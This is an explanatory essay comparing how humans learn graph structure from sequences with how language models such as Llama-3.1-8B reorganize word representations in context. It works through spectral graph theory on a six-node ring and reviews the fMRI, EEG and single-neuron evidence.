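# Human graph learning and the in-context reorganization of representations in language models

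## What is being compared, and what makes a representation spectral?

Graph learning is the study of how people learn a network of links when they see only a sequence of items. A graph is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them, and the links determine which item can follow which in the sequence. *How humans learn and represent networks* (Lynn and Bassett, 2020) surveys the field, from studies of infants finding word boundaries in a stream of syllables to brain scans of adults. More recently, researchers have given the same kind of sequence to large language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text, and examined how the models' internal vectors are arranged. Some of the layouts look "spectral", which means, roughly, that they follow the smoothest patterns the graph allows.

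In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) chose 12 pictures of objects for each of 23 volunteers and assigned them at random to the 12 nodes of a graph. They showed each picture for two seconds, in an order that followed the graph's links. The volunteers pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether each picture was in its normal orientation or mirrored. The instructions didn't mention any sequence or structure. The volunteers saw 12 blocks of 133 pictures. The next day, they saw seven of the pictures in random order in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Each of the 42 possible ordered pairs of different pictures occurred equally often, so the researchers could test whether the response to a picture depended on its distance on the graph from the preceding one.

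Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They placed common words such as apple, sand and math at random on the nodes of a square grid. The prompt was the sequence of words along a walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours. For each word in the prompt, they recorded the internal vectors the model computed and the probability it gave to every possible next word. They did the same with a ring and a hexagonal lattice.

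Park and colleagues connect the two lines of work themselves. They write that a picture version of their task has produced "very similar results with human subjects", citing Garvert and colleagues among others. If this is true in a strong sense, neuroscientists had already found in humans the kind of smooth, graph-shaped features seen in a trained network. It could also be true in a much weaker sense, because the mathematics of graphs may lead many different codes toward the same layout, whatever produces them.

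### Three claims inside one word

"Precedent" can mean that people and models share a geometry, that they share a mechanism, or that they use the geometry for the same purpose. Evidence for one of these gives little support to the others.

The most modest claim is that the two systems have the same geometry, meaning that both represent the same nodes as close together and the same nodes as far apart. The scanner yields a response to each pair of pictures, while the model yields a vector for each word, so the two kinds of data have to be compared through distances. We also have to determine which distance on the graph fits best: the number of links, straight-line distance in a drawing, or one of the measures that count every path.

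The claim that people and language models share a mechanism means that the same kind of computation produces the layout in both. Shared geometry doesn't imply this, because different computations can produce the same layout. In the six-node ring below, a code that only tallies expected future visits has the same layout as one built by explicitly calculating eigenvectors.

Same use means that the system relies on the layout for something, such as predicting the next item or finding a route. Garvert and colleagues note that their volunteers did not have to use the associative structure for any task. A language model, however, always predicts the next word, and in this prompt the links determine which predictions are good. Even so, a model could in principle predict well by looking up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt, with the layout as a by-product. To support a claim about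 use, an experimenter has to change the layout and show that the behaviour changes, or set a new problem that only a system with the layout could solve.

### A ring of six nodes

Six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, form a ring when an edge joins each node to the next and node 5 to node 0. The adjacency matrix A records the edges. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, so row 0 of the ring's matrix is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The degree of a node is its number of edges, which is 2 for every node in the ring.

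A random walk moves at each step from the current node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The transition matrix P holds the probabilities of these steps. For simple graphs, Lynn and Bassett give the probability of moving from a node to any one of its neighbours as 1 divided by the node's degree. Row 0 of P is therefore 0, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½. A learner can't see P and has to estimate it, most simply by counting how often each step has occurred. In the sequence 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 5, 0, 1, the walker leaves node 0 three times, twice for node 1 and once for node 5, so the estimated probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓, while the true ones are both ½.

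Neither experiment always used a pure random walk. Garvert and colleagues required at least three other pictures between two showings of the same one, which rules out stepping straight back. On the six-node ring, that rule would force the walk to keep going in one direction. For their ring prompts, Park and colleagues sampled random pairs of neighbours instead of walking the graph, so the step from one pair to the next gives no information about the links. P is therefore a good first approximation of what the learners saw.

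The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. For the ring, row 0 of L is 2, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1. The literature has no single convention for which matrix is "the" graph Laplacian, and several normalized versions also go by that name (von Luxburg, 2007, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*). Here it always means D − A.

All three matrices act on patterns, where a pattern x gives one number to each node, like a temperature at each of six places. Multiplying x by P replaces each node's number with the average over its neighbours. Multiplying x by L replaces it with the sum of its differences from its neighbours. Park and colleagues score representations by their Dirichlet energy, xᵀLx, which is the sum of the squared differences across all edges. Low energy means that neighbours have similar values. If each node carries a vector instead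 of a single number, as a word in a language model does, the energy is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of linked nodes.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The ring has six of them, and P and L share them all:

| Values at nodes 0 to 5 | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
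| 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 0, 0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87, −0.87 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 4 |

The second and third rows are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around the ring. The fourth and fifth complete two cycles, and the last row changes sign at every step. *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications* (Spielman, 2004) gives the general rule that, on a ring of n nodes, a wave with k cycles has Laplacian eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(2πk/n). The same wave has eigenvalue cos(2πk/n) under P. For example, in the one-cycle cosine, node 1 has the value 0.5 and its neighbours have 1 and −0.5. The neighbours' average is 0.25, which is node 1's value multiplied by the eigenvalue 0.5.

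Going around the ring, the cosine pattern changes by 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so its energy, the sum of the squares of these changes, is 3. The alternating pattern changes by 2 at each of the six edges, so its energy is 6 × 4 = 24. This is higher partly because the alternating pattern has larger values. Dividing each energy by the sum of the squared values (3 for the cosine, 6 for the alternating pattern) corrects for this and gives 1 and 4, the Laplacian eigenvalues in the table. In general, an eigenvalue of L is the energy of its eigenvector divided by the sum of the eigenvector's squared values, so sorting the eigenvectors by eigenvalue sorts them from smooth to jagged. The smooth ones are called low-frequency components, by analogy with sound.

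Some papers' definitions of the energy differ by a factor of two, which causes confusion. Spielman sums the differences once per edge, as above. Park and colleagues sum over ordered pairs of nodes, so the edge between 0 and 1 is counted as both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the two energies are 6 and 48. Von Luxburg also sums over ordered pairs but multiplies by ½ to compensate. Park and colleagues' appendix equates their doubled sum with xᵀLx, but it equals 2xᵀLx. This error doesn't affect their argument, because doubling every energy doesn't change the order of the patterns.

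### The circle, and what counts as spectral

To draw the ring, we use each node's values in the cosine and sine patterns as its x and y coordinates. Node 0 goes to (1, 0), node 1 to (0.5, 0.87), node 2 to (−0.5, 0.87), node 3 to (−1, 0), and nodes 4 and 5 to the mirror images of 2 and 1 below the horizontal axis. These six points are evenly spaced around a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only the list of edges.

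This is a spectral embedding, a layout that places each node by its values in the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian. The constant pattern is the smoothest of all, with zero energy, but the embedding skips it because it gives every node the same value. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania give the same method for drawing graphs in general, with the caution that two different nodes can land on the same spot. This happens with the ring's two-cycle patterns. Plotting the fourth row of the table against the fifth puts node 0 on node 3, node 1 on node 4, and node 2 on node 5, so the hexagon collapses into a triangle.

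The cosine and the sine have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of the circle gives an equally valid pair of eigenvectors. We can therefore test only whether a brain's or a model's representation fills the plane that the pair spans, since a ring has no unique second eigenvector.

Whether a representation is spectral is a matter of degree. On the ring, patterns that average to zero have an energy per unit of squared size between 1 and 4, where lower means smoother. A random pattern of this kind would have an energy of 2.4 on average, the mean of the five non-zero eigenvalues. A representation is spectral to the extent that most of its variation is in the patterns at the low end of that range.

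Many codes encode the whole graph without meeting this standard. Suppose a system represented each node by its row of P, which lists what can come next. A learner using this code could know every transition perfectly, but its representation would look nothing like a circle. Nodes 0 and 2 share a neighbour (node 1), while nodes 0 and 1 share none, so nodes two steps apart are more alike than nodes with a direct link. Half of the variation between the rows lies in the alternating pattern, the most jagged pattern on the ring.

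The successor representation changes this by looking further ahead. It describes each node by the number of future visits expected to every other node, with visits counting less the more steps away they are. If each extra step halves the weight, the eigenvectors of this table on the ring are still the ones above, and the eigenvalues become 2, 1.33, 1.33, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.67. Excluding the constant pattern, the cosine and the sine now account for about two thirds of the variation, and directly linked nodes are the most alike. So a system that only adds up expected visits has a largely spectral code without having computed an eigenvector. Garvert and colleagues compare their brain data with a measure from the same family, built from A instead of P, which has the same eigenvectors on the ring.

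### From a model's vectors to a picture

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of these models, describes how each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. Attention heads inside the layers bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Without them, the vector for "apple" would be the same wherever the word appeared and whatever came before it.

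A model's weights are the numbers that define its layers and heads. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model processes a prompt, also called the context. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by the prompt alone. So in the experiment by Park and colleagues, anything the model learns about the grid exists only in the vectors it computes for that prompt.

Those vectors vary from one occurrence of a word to the next, so Park and colleagues average them at one layer over each word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. To make sure that every word appears in this window, they run as many prompts as there are nodes and start each one from a different node. The result is the mean token representation, one vector per node, which has too many dimensions to plot.

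Principal component analysis (PCA) can plot high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. It subtracts the average of all the vectors, finds the direction along which the resulting points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest spread, and so on. The first two directions are the axes of the plot. If six word vectors formed a hexagon in some plane of the high-dimensional space, with a little noise in all other directions, PCA would find the plane and show the hexagon. Subtracting the average also removes the constant pattern, which the spectral embedding leaves out too.

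But PCA does not use the graph. It ranks directions by the amount of variation, whereas the Laplacian ranks patterns by smoothness. The two agree only if the representation puts most of its variation into the smooth patterns, and whether it does is an empirical question. The energy can also be misleading, since it falls to zero if all the vectors become identical, and halving every vector cuts it to a quarter without changing the layout. Park and colleagues therefore report a version in which they first centre the representations and divide by their standard deviation.

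### When some nodes have more links than others

On the ring every node has degree 2, so L equals 2I − 2P (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every pattern as it is) and A equals 2P. All three matrices must then have the same eigenvectors. Cut the link between 5 and 0 and the agreement ends. The ring is now a line, its two end nodes have degree 1, and the smoothest pattern that distinguishes the two ends depends on the matrix. Scaled to start at 1, the three versions are:

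| Matrix | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −1 |
| P | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −1.25 | −1 |

L and P nearly agree. The adjacency matrix gives more weight to well-connected nodes and puts nodes 1 and 4 further out than the ends of the line, so a drawing based on it would fold back at the ends. Its leading eigenvector also isn't constant.

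The exact relation between L and P depends on the node degrees. Von Luxburg shows that the eigenvectors of the "random-walk Laplacian" I − P, which are also those of P, solve Lu = λDu, whereas those of the ordinary Laplacian solve Lu = λu. A further normalized version, which *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) also sets out, multiplies each entry of u by the square root of the node's degree. *Spectral clustering under degree heterogeneity* (2021) builds its embedding from the random-walk version and, again, leaves out the constant eigenvector. In the experimental papers, "spectral" could therefore refer to any of these layouts, and on a graph with unequal degrees, a close match to one is only a fairly close match to another.

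Researchers who study human learning have their own reason to prefer graphs in which every node has the same degree, or number of neighbours. Every permitted step then has the same probability, so people can't be responding to differences in how common the steps are. Lynn and Bassett credit this design to *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, by Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues. Its graph has 15 nodes, each with four neighbours, in three communities, which are groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them. On such a graph the choice of matrix doesn't matter. The smoothest non-constant patterns are nearly flat within each community and change between communities.

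The square grid in the language-model work lacks this property. In a 4 × 4 grid the corners have degree 2, the other border nodes 3 and the four central nodes 4, so a random walker also visits the centre more often. Spielman shows that the Laplacian eigenvectors of a grid come from those of a line. The two smoothest non-constant ones vary from left to right and from top to bottom, which is why the spectral embedding of a grid looks like a grid. Its spacing is uneven, however. For a line of four nodes the smoothest non-constant pattern has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, which leaves a gap of 0.77 in the middle and 0.54 on either side. Park and colleagues notice a similar stretch in the centre of their model's grid and attribute it to how often the walk visits the central words. The Laplacian eigenvectors predict some of this stretch, although they are computed without using visit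 frequencies.

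## What does the brain record after a walk through a hidden graph, and is it spectral?

Neuroscientists who study graph learning compare the brain's responses to pairs of items in two main ways. Pattern similarity is the correlation between the activity patterns that two items evoke across many voxels (the small volumes of tissue in a scan) or electrodes. Repetition suppression, also called fMRI adaptation, is the drop in a region's response to an item when the item follows one that the region represents similarly. Both measures give a single number for each pair of items, which limits what they can reveal about the underlying code.

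### Communities without surprising steps

Schapiro and colleagues wanted to know why people divide continuous experience into separate events. The usual explanation was that an event ends when the next moment becomes hard to predict. Their 15-node graph removes that cue, because a step into another community is as likely as any other step.

In each community of five nodes, three link to all the other members. The other two, the gateways, each link to those three and to a gateway in another community, but not to each other. Of the graph's 30 links, 3 cross between communities, so a random walk changes community once every ten steps on average. The items were fractal-like images, each shown for one second with gaps of one, three or five seconds, according to *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*, which used the experiment as a test case.

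People came to perceive crossings between communities as boundaries between events. Schapiro and colleagues found the communities reflected in where people divided the sequence, in repetition suppression, and in patterns of activity across voxels.

These results don't rule out a code for direct links alone. Of the 30 pairs of nodes within communities, 27 are linked, compared with only 3 of the 75 pairs that span two communities. A region that registered only direct links would therefore show most of the community effect. A code for direct links and a code for communities make opposite predictions only for a few pairs of gateways, because two gateways of the same community are unlinked, while a gateway and its partner across the border are linked.

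A later experiment with scalp electrodes (EEG) gave a mixed result. *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* reports an average pattern similarity of 0.35 for pairs of items from the same community and 0.29 for pairs that spanned a learned boundary (p = 0.02). Pairs that spanned a new boundary, introduced after learning, averaged 0.31, which did not differ reliably from either of the other values. The data support a small effect of learned communities on brain activity.

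### A graded signal in the entorhinal cortex

With three communities, the main contrast is between pairs in the same community and pairs in different ones. Garvert and colleagues could test for a more graded effect of distance because the seven pictures they showed in the scanner were one, two or three links apart. Each picture appeared for one second. On one trial in ten, the volunteers reported whether the preceding picture had contained a small grey patch, a task unrelated to the graph. When asked afterwards, none of them knew that the previous day's sequence had followed a structure.

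If a brain region represents neighbouring pictures on the graph similarly, its response to a picture should be weakest just after a neighbour and grow with the distance between the two pictures. The researchers found this pattern on both sides of the brain in the entorhinal cortex, which lies beside the hippocampus. Within a preselected area covering the entorhinal cortex and the adjoining subiculum, the peak t values were 4.42 on the left and 4.75 on the right, with corrected p-values of 0.014 and 0.006. In a larger area that included the hippocampus, the left peak narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). No cluster elsewhere was significant after whole-brain correction.

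Measuring an effect where it looks strongest exaggerates it. Garvert and colleagues therefore repeated the test at a coordinate from an earlier study of how people represent goal direction. The response there also varied with graph distance (p = 0.0003). It was larger after a picture three links away than after a picture two links away (p = 0.004), but the responses at one and two links didn't differ reliably (p = 0.11).

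The researchers also tested two other explanations for the signal at this coordinate. Neighbours on the graph appear close together in time, so the signal might reflect the usual delay between two pictures. When one regression included both the number of links and the average delay, the number of links predicted the signal (p = 0.003) and the delay did not (p = 0.22). The second explanation was that the signal depended on direction. By chance, volunteers had seen some steps more often one way than the other, so the researchers could compute directional distances from each person's experience and compare them with an average of the two directions. Only the averaged distance predicted the signal.

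This symmetry matters for interpreting the signal as a prediction. A person who recorded only which picture tended to follow which would have a directional record, but the brain signal was closer to the undirected graph. That graph's matrices A and L are symmetric, so their eigenvectors are orthogonal.

The researchers arranged the responses in a 7 × 7 table, averaged it across volunteers, and drew a map from it using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that the distances between them match a table as closely as possible. Distances on the map correlated at 0.65 with link distances on the true graph. For comparison, the researchers generated all 68,295 connected graphs with seven links on the same nodes, and only 0.28% of these matched the map as well as the true graph did. None of the true graph's links crossed on the map, although that was also true of 13% of the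 alternatives. The map is good evidence that the signal contains the graph, but it comes from a single point in the brain and an average over 23 people, so it doesn't show that each volunteer had such a map.

### Recordings from inside the skull

The blood-oxygen signal in fMRI changes slowly. Stiso, Lynn and colleagues (2022), in *Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning*, analysed recordings from 11 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical monitoring. The patients watched a row of ten squares and pressed the matching key whenever one was outlined in red. The order of the highlighted squares followed a 1,000-step walk on a graph of ten nodes, each with four neighbours. Seven patients had a graph with two communities of five nodes, and the other four had a ring lattice that linked each node to its nearest and next-nearest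 neighbours.

The researchers used each patient's reaction times to estimate how far that person blurred the sequence in memory, then calculated the table of transition probabilities the person should have learned. They also measured how much the activity at each electrode contact differed between every pair of squares. A contact counted as a match if its correlation with the learned table was higher than in at least 95 of 100 versions with the trial order shifted, and higher than its correlation with the true graph.

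In total, 46 contacts (5.0%) passed. Stiso and colleagues state that their criteria should produce false positives at a rate just under 5%, so about this many contacts would be expected to pass even if none reflected the graph.

The researchers concentrate instead on regions where more than 5% of contacts passed. Among the regions they emphasise, the amygdala had the highest rate, with 3 of 11 contacts passing. If each contact independently had a 5% chance of passing, three or more out of eleven would pass about 1.5% of the time, but the researchers tabulated more than 40 regions, so one such result is weak evidence. In the hippocampus, 2 of 51 contacts passed. In the parahippocampal gyrus, which includes the entorhinal cortex, 1 of 23 passed, and that contact was probably outside the entorhinal part. The study therefore adds little support for Garvert and colleagues' location, though it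 also had few contacts there to test it.

When the researchers projected the activity of the matching contacts onto two dimensions, the two communities separated in every patient who had seen the community graph, with at most one node on the wrong side. However, they had chosen those contacts because their activity resembled a table in which the communities already stood out, so the choice itself would produce some separation even in noisy data. A stronger test would choose the contacts from half of the trials and look for the communities in the other half.

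Recordings from individual neurons provide more direct evidence because they don't rely on repetition suppression. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports recordings from single cells in patients with implanted electrodes who watched a complex sequence of images. The neurons gradually changed their activity to reflect the sequence, though the patients received no instructions, and the change persisted after the sequence ended. The structure recovered from the neurons' combined activity closely resembled the graph and also reflected the probability of upcoming images. The experimenters linked learning to replay, in which neurons spontaneously repeat the activity from earlier paths through the graph at higher speed. These results support both the location of the signal and its graph-like structure.

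### A second look at the medial temporal lobe

Garvert and Behrens also co-wrote a follow-up study, *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* (Baram, Nili and colleagues, 2026). The team trained 23 people for three days on two graphs that had the same shape and the same 17 objects, but each object had a different position in each graph. A red or blue background showed which graph currently mattered. Unlike the 2017 volunteers, these participants practised pairs of objects and searched for routes between them. In the scanner, they sometimes had to decide which of two objects was fewer steps from a third. The team scanned 22 of them again one to seven days after the first session.

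This allowed a partial replication with a task in which the graph was useful. Baram and colleagues combined both graphs and both sessions and found distance-dependent repetition suppression in the left medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The peak was significant after correction within the same entorhinal and subicular area as in 2017 (p = 0.03), but fell just short of significance in a larger area (p = 0.053). A pattern-similarity analysis initially gave a consistent result (p = 0.015), but the evidence weakened to p = 0.072 once the researchers removed comparisons of each object with itself, which visual similarity could inflate.

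The results were less clear than in the earlier study. In the second session, the signal for the currently relevant graph had disappeared, while the signal for the irrelevant one remained. Distance on the irrelevant graph only slightly influenced people's choices, so the strength of a graph's brain signal is a poor guide to how much people use that graph.

The more robust finding was in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The response there depended on the distance between positions even when the two objects came from different graphs, so it reflected the graphs' shared shape regardless of which object occupied which position. This effect emerged between the two sessions and remained significant after correction across the whole brain (p = 0.003). Baram and colleagues found no comparable increase in the entorhinal cortex, but loss of scanner signal there might have hidden one.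 They name the small sample as a key limitation and call for a larger replication.

### Different formulas, same eigenvectors

So far "distance" has mostly meant the number of links on the shortest path. The case for a predictive brain code depends on other measures, which count every path between two nodes and give longer paths less weight.

One of them is the successor representation, the table of discounted future visits. The nth power of P contains the probabilities of being at each node after n steps. Weighting these by a discount g between 0 and 1 and adding them up gives

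I + gP + g²P² + g³P³ + … = (I − gP)⁻¹.

Garvert and colleagues use A in place of P, so they count paths instead of averaging over a walker's choices. They report a discount of 0.85 times the largest eigenvalue of A. The sum converges only if the discount is less than 1 divided by that eigenvalue, so they presumably used 0.85 divided by it. If every node has the same degree, their formula then matches the one above with g = 0.85.

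Their main measure is communicability, the matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …. It also counts all paths, but divides the number of paths of length n by n factorial. They preferred it because it has no discount to fit. (In their regressions they reverse its sign so that it increases with distance.)

Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, start from memory errors. They suppose that a person who sees a new item tries to recall the one just before it, but sometimes recalls an earlier item by mistake. The person then counts a transition that never happened. The probability of slipping back by a further step falls by a constant factor h = e^(−β), where β measures how precise the memory is. This exponential form follows from their assumption that the brain balances the size of its errors against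 the cost of precise memories. After a long walk, the person's estimate of the transition matrix approaches

(1 − h)P(I − hP)⁻¹.

When h = 0, the estimate is P itself, and as h approaches 1, it loses all information about the graph. Between these extremes, the communities stand out more clearly than the individual links. Stiso and colleagues fitted this model to their patients' reaction times.

The formulas have a common structure. If x is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then multiplying x by P n times only multiplies it by λⁿ. Any weighted sum of powers of P therefore has x as an eigenvector too. The successor representation multiplies it by 1/(1 − gλ), and the memory-error model by (1 − h)λ/(1 − hλ). On a graph where every node has degree d, A equals dP, so exp(A) also has x as an eigenvector and multiplies it by e^(dλ). On the six-node ring the multipliers are:

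| Pattern on the ring | Successor representation, g = 0.8 | exp(A) | Memory-error model, h = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 5 | 7.39 | 1 |
| One cycle (two patterns) | 1.67 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| Two cycles (two patterns) | 0.71 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Alternating | 0.56 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

The successor representation and exp(A) both give smooth patterns more weight than jagged ones, and exp(A) does so more steeply. The memory-error model has two negative weights, but with the same discount h, its table is just the successor table with 1 subtracted from each diagonal entry and every entry then multiplied by (1 − h)/h. The diagonal entries describe how each node relates to itself. Garvert and colleagues never repeated a picture, and Stiso and colleagues compared only different squares, so neither experiment could distinguish the successor representation from the memory-error model, even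 with perfect data.

On a graph with unequal degrees, such as the one Garvert and colleagues used, the agreement is only partial. Their two measures still have the same eigenvectors because both are built from A, but a successor representation built from P has different ones.

### Why the graded signal fits them all

The values that an experiment could compare are the entries for pairs of different nodes. On the ring there are only three kinds of pair, and the last column below gives the values for a code that stores nothing except the cosine and the sine. It's the inner product of two nodes' positions on the circle:

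| Steps apart | Successor representation, g = 0.8 | exp(A) | Memory-error model, h = 0.8 | Circle only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.13 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −1.00 |

Across the 15 pairs of nodes, the successor representation correlates with exp(A) at 0.999 and with the circle at 0.99. Even plain link distance, with its sign reversed, correlates with each column at 0.95 or more. The measures agree this closely because the ring is so symmetric, and they differ more on larger graphs. But differences as small as those on the ring would be undetectable in fMRI data, where the best map correlated with the graph at 0.65.

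In the brain data, Garvert and colleagues found peak t values of 5.47 and 5.79 for communicability and 4.80 and 4.66 for the successor representation, close to the values for link distance. The higher values for communicability suggest that it may fit better, but the paper doesn't report a direct comparison of these measures in the scanner data. It does compare communicability with straight-line distance in a drawing of the graph, and communicability remained significant in the left hemisphere (p = 0.006). In a separate behavioural group, reaction times followed communicability when link distance and straight-line distance were included as competing predictors.

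They conclude that the brain's map is not Euclidean. The result counts against a flat drawing with links of equal length, but not against a Euclidean layout with more dimensions. All the eigenvalues of exp(A) are positive, so we can always place the nodes in a Euclidean space where their inner products equal the entries of exp(A). The coordinates are the eigenvectors of A, each multiplied by the square root of its weight in exp(A).

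A reconstructed map doesn't tell us how the brain stores the graph. On the ring, the cosine and sine account for 86% of the non-constant part of the layout when it is computed from exp(A), and 63% when it is computed from the successor representation with g = 0.8. A method that keeps the two largest dimensions will draw the circle in either case. Stiso and colleagues note that classical multidimensional scaling gives the same layout as principal component analysis when the input consists of Euclidean distances. The smooth eigenvectors appear in the plot because the method selects the directions with the most variation, and a graded similarity signal varies most along those eigenvectors.

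Community graphs make the codes still harder to tell apart. On the 15-node graph, the two patterns that distinguish the communities have eigenvalue 0.89 under P, and the next two have 0.16. A successor representation with g = 0.8 weights the first pair by 3.5 and the second by 1.1. A region that stored just the two community patterns would therefore look much like one that stored the full successor representation, and both would produce the result Schapiro and colleagues reported.

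Comparing pairs of gateways is one way to estimate the weights. With a short horizon, the successor representation makes two linked gateways on opposite sides of a border more alike than the two unlinked gateways of one community. When the discount g exceeds 0.8, the unlinked pair is more alike, as it is under communicability. A good measurement of these pairs could rule out some versions of each model and narrow down the discount, but it would still describe only a single table of similarities, not how different neurons contribute to it.

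Better repetition suppression scans would not close this last gap, because the method provides only pairwise values. Suppose six neurons each follow one eigenvector of the ring, scaled by the square root of its successor weight. Suppose six others each respond most to their own node and less to nodes further away. With suitable tuning, the second group is a rotation of the first, so the distance between the responses to any two nodes is the same in both groups. An analysis of pairwise distances therefore cannot distinguish a brain that contains the first group from one that contains the second.

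### Grid cells, and what would count as evidence

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) presents the theory that links eigenvectors to the activity of neurons. The theory builds on two kinds of cell. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

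In the theory, each place cell corresponds to a column of the successor representation. It fires more at locations from which the animal can expect to reach the cell's preferred place soon. Grid cells correspond to eigenvectors of the same table. In an open room, these eigenvectors are waves that repeat at regular intervals, like the patterns on the ring but in two dimensions, and the smoother ones have wider spacing. Keeping only the first few eigenvectors would compress the table and remove noise from its predictions.

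The support for the eigenvector part of the theory comes mainly from recordings of rodents moving through physical space. Garvert and colleagues say the theory accounts for several properties of place cells and grid cells. They also cite Dordek and colleagues, who obtained grid-like patterns as principal components of place-cell activity. So even in rodents, a regular firing pattern is compatible with more than one explanation.

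Humans also have grid cells in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex. Baram and colleagues review fMRI studies that found grid-like signals in people moving through abstract two-dimensional spaces. Those spaces had continuous dimensions, unlike a graph of unrelated objects. They write that it "is yet to be shown" whether the cells that form grids in two dimensions also encode other structures, and they call any link between their own prefrontal map and grid cells "purely speculative".

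The location of the 2017 signal doesn't show whether the code is spectral either. Garvert and colleagues found the signal in the entorhinal cortex, where the theory places the eigenvectors, but they measured a graded similarity, which the theory also predicts for place cells in the hippocampus. A full set of eigenvector cells with the right weights would produce this similarity, and so would cells that each respond to one object and its neighbours.

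Some progress is possible with similarity data. Garvert, Stiso and Baram and their colleagues each compared brain activity with a whole table of distances. One could instead build a separate table for each eigenvector and estimate each table's weight. Under the successor representation, the weights should fall gradually along the curve 1/(1 − gλ), while under a compressed code they should cut off sharply after the first few eigenvectors. If different brain regions represented different eigenvectors, or if training changed one without the others, that would be evidence that the brain handles them separately. The graph should have no repeated eigenvalues, because their individual eigenvectors aren't uniquely defined, as on the ring.

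Recordings from single neurons could test the claim more directly. For each cell, the test would subtract the mean from the average firing rates at the nodes, then divide the Dirichlet energy of the resulting values by their sum of squares. On the ring, this ratio is 1.43 for a cell that follows one column of the successor representation with g = 0.8, and 1, 3 or 4 for a cell that follows a single eigenvector. The smoothest eigenvectors are the least useful for this test, because one broad wave looks much like the response of a cell with one preferred node. A cell that follows an eigenvector with two cycles around the ring is easier to recognise. It would fire strongly at nodes 0 and 3, on opposite sides of the ring, and weakly at the four nodes between them, whereas a successor cell that prefers node 0 would fire least at node 3.

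## What happens inside a language model that reads a walk through a graph?

With an open language model, researchers can record every vector the model computes at each word and layer, so they don't have to infer the layout from pairwise comparisons as they do with a brain scan. They still have to choose which vectors to average and which few of several thousand dimensions to plot, and these choices affect what they see.

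### Sixteen words and 24 links

Park and colleagues mainly used a grid of 16 words. Arditi (2026) reproduced the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and lists the words: apple, bird, car, egg, house, milk, plane, opera, box, sand, sun, mango, rock, math, code and phone. Each is a single token when a space precedes it. The words have no obvious relation to one another, but the model already learned their meanings in training. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a prompt could replace a word's meaning with a position on the grid.

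The 4 × 4 grid has 24 links, and a long random walk crosses them all equally often, about 58 times each in a prompt of 1,400 words. But in a window of 50 words, a corner word appears only about twice and a central word about four times. An average over so few occurrences is noisy, which is another reason to run 16 prompts instead of one.

The ring had ten nodes and the hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice had 30. The ring prompts were random pairs of neighbours, so any of the ten words could follow the second word of a pair. At that point, even a perfect predictor would give the current word's two neighbours a combined probability of only 0.2. Pairs are more practical than a random walk on large rings, because the walk keeps doubling back. On a ring of 50 nodes, which Park and colleagues also tried, a random walk takes 1,225 steps on average to visit every node. The ring results also show that the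 model can form a layout from a list of links, without a continuous walk.

### From meanings to positions

In the early layers, the layout still partly reflects what the words mean. One of the rings included both "apple" and "orange". Park and colleagues found the two words close together in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, but by about layer 26 the words were on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as they were in the graph. Both the ring and the grid were clearer in deeper layers and with longer prompts.

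The best layer depended on the graph. Park and colleagues show the grid at layer 26, but they used layer 10 to measure how well the ring matched its spectral embedding, because the ring was visible there. Choosing a layer after seeing the plots makes the match look somewhat better than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

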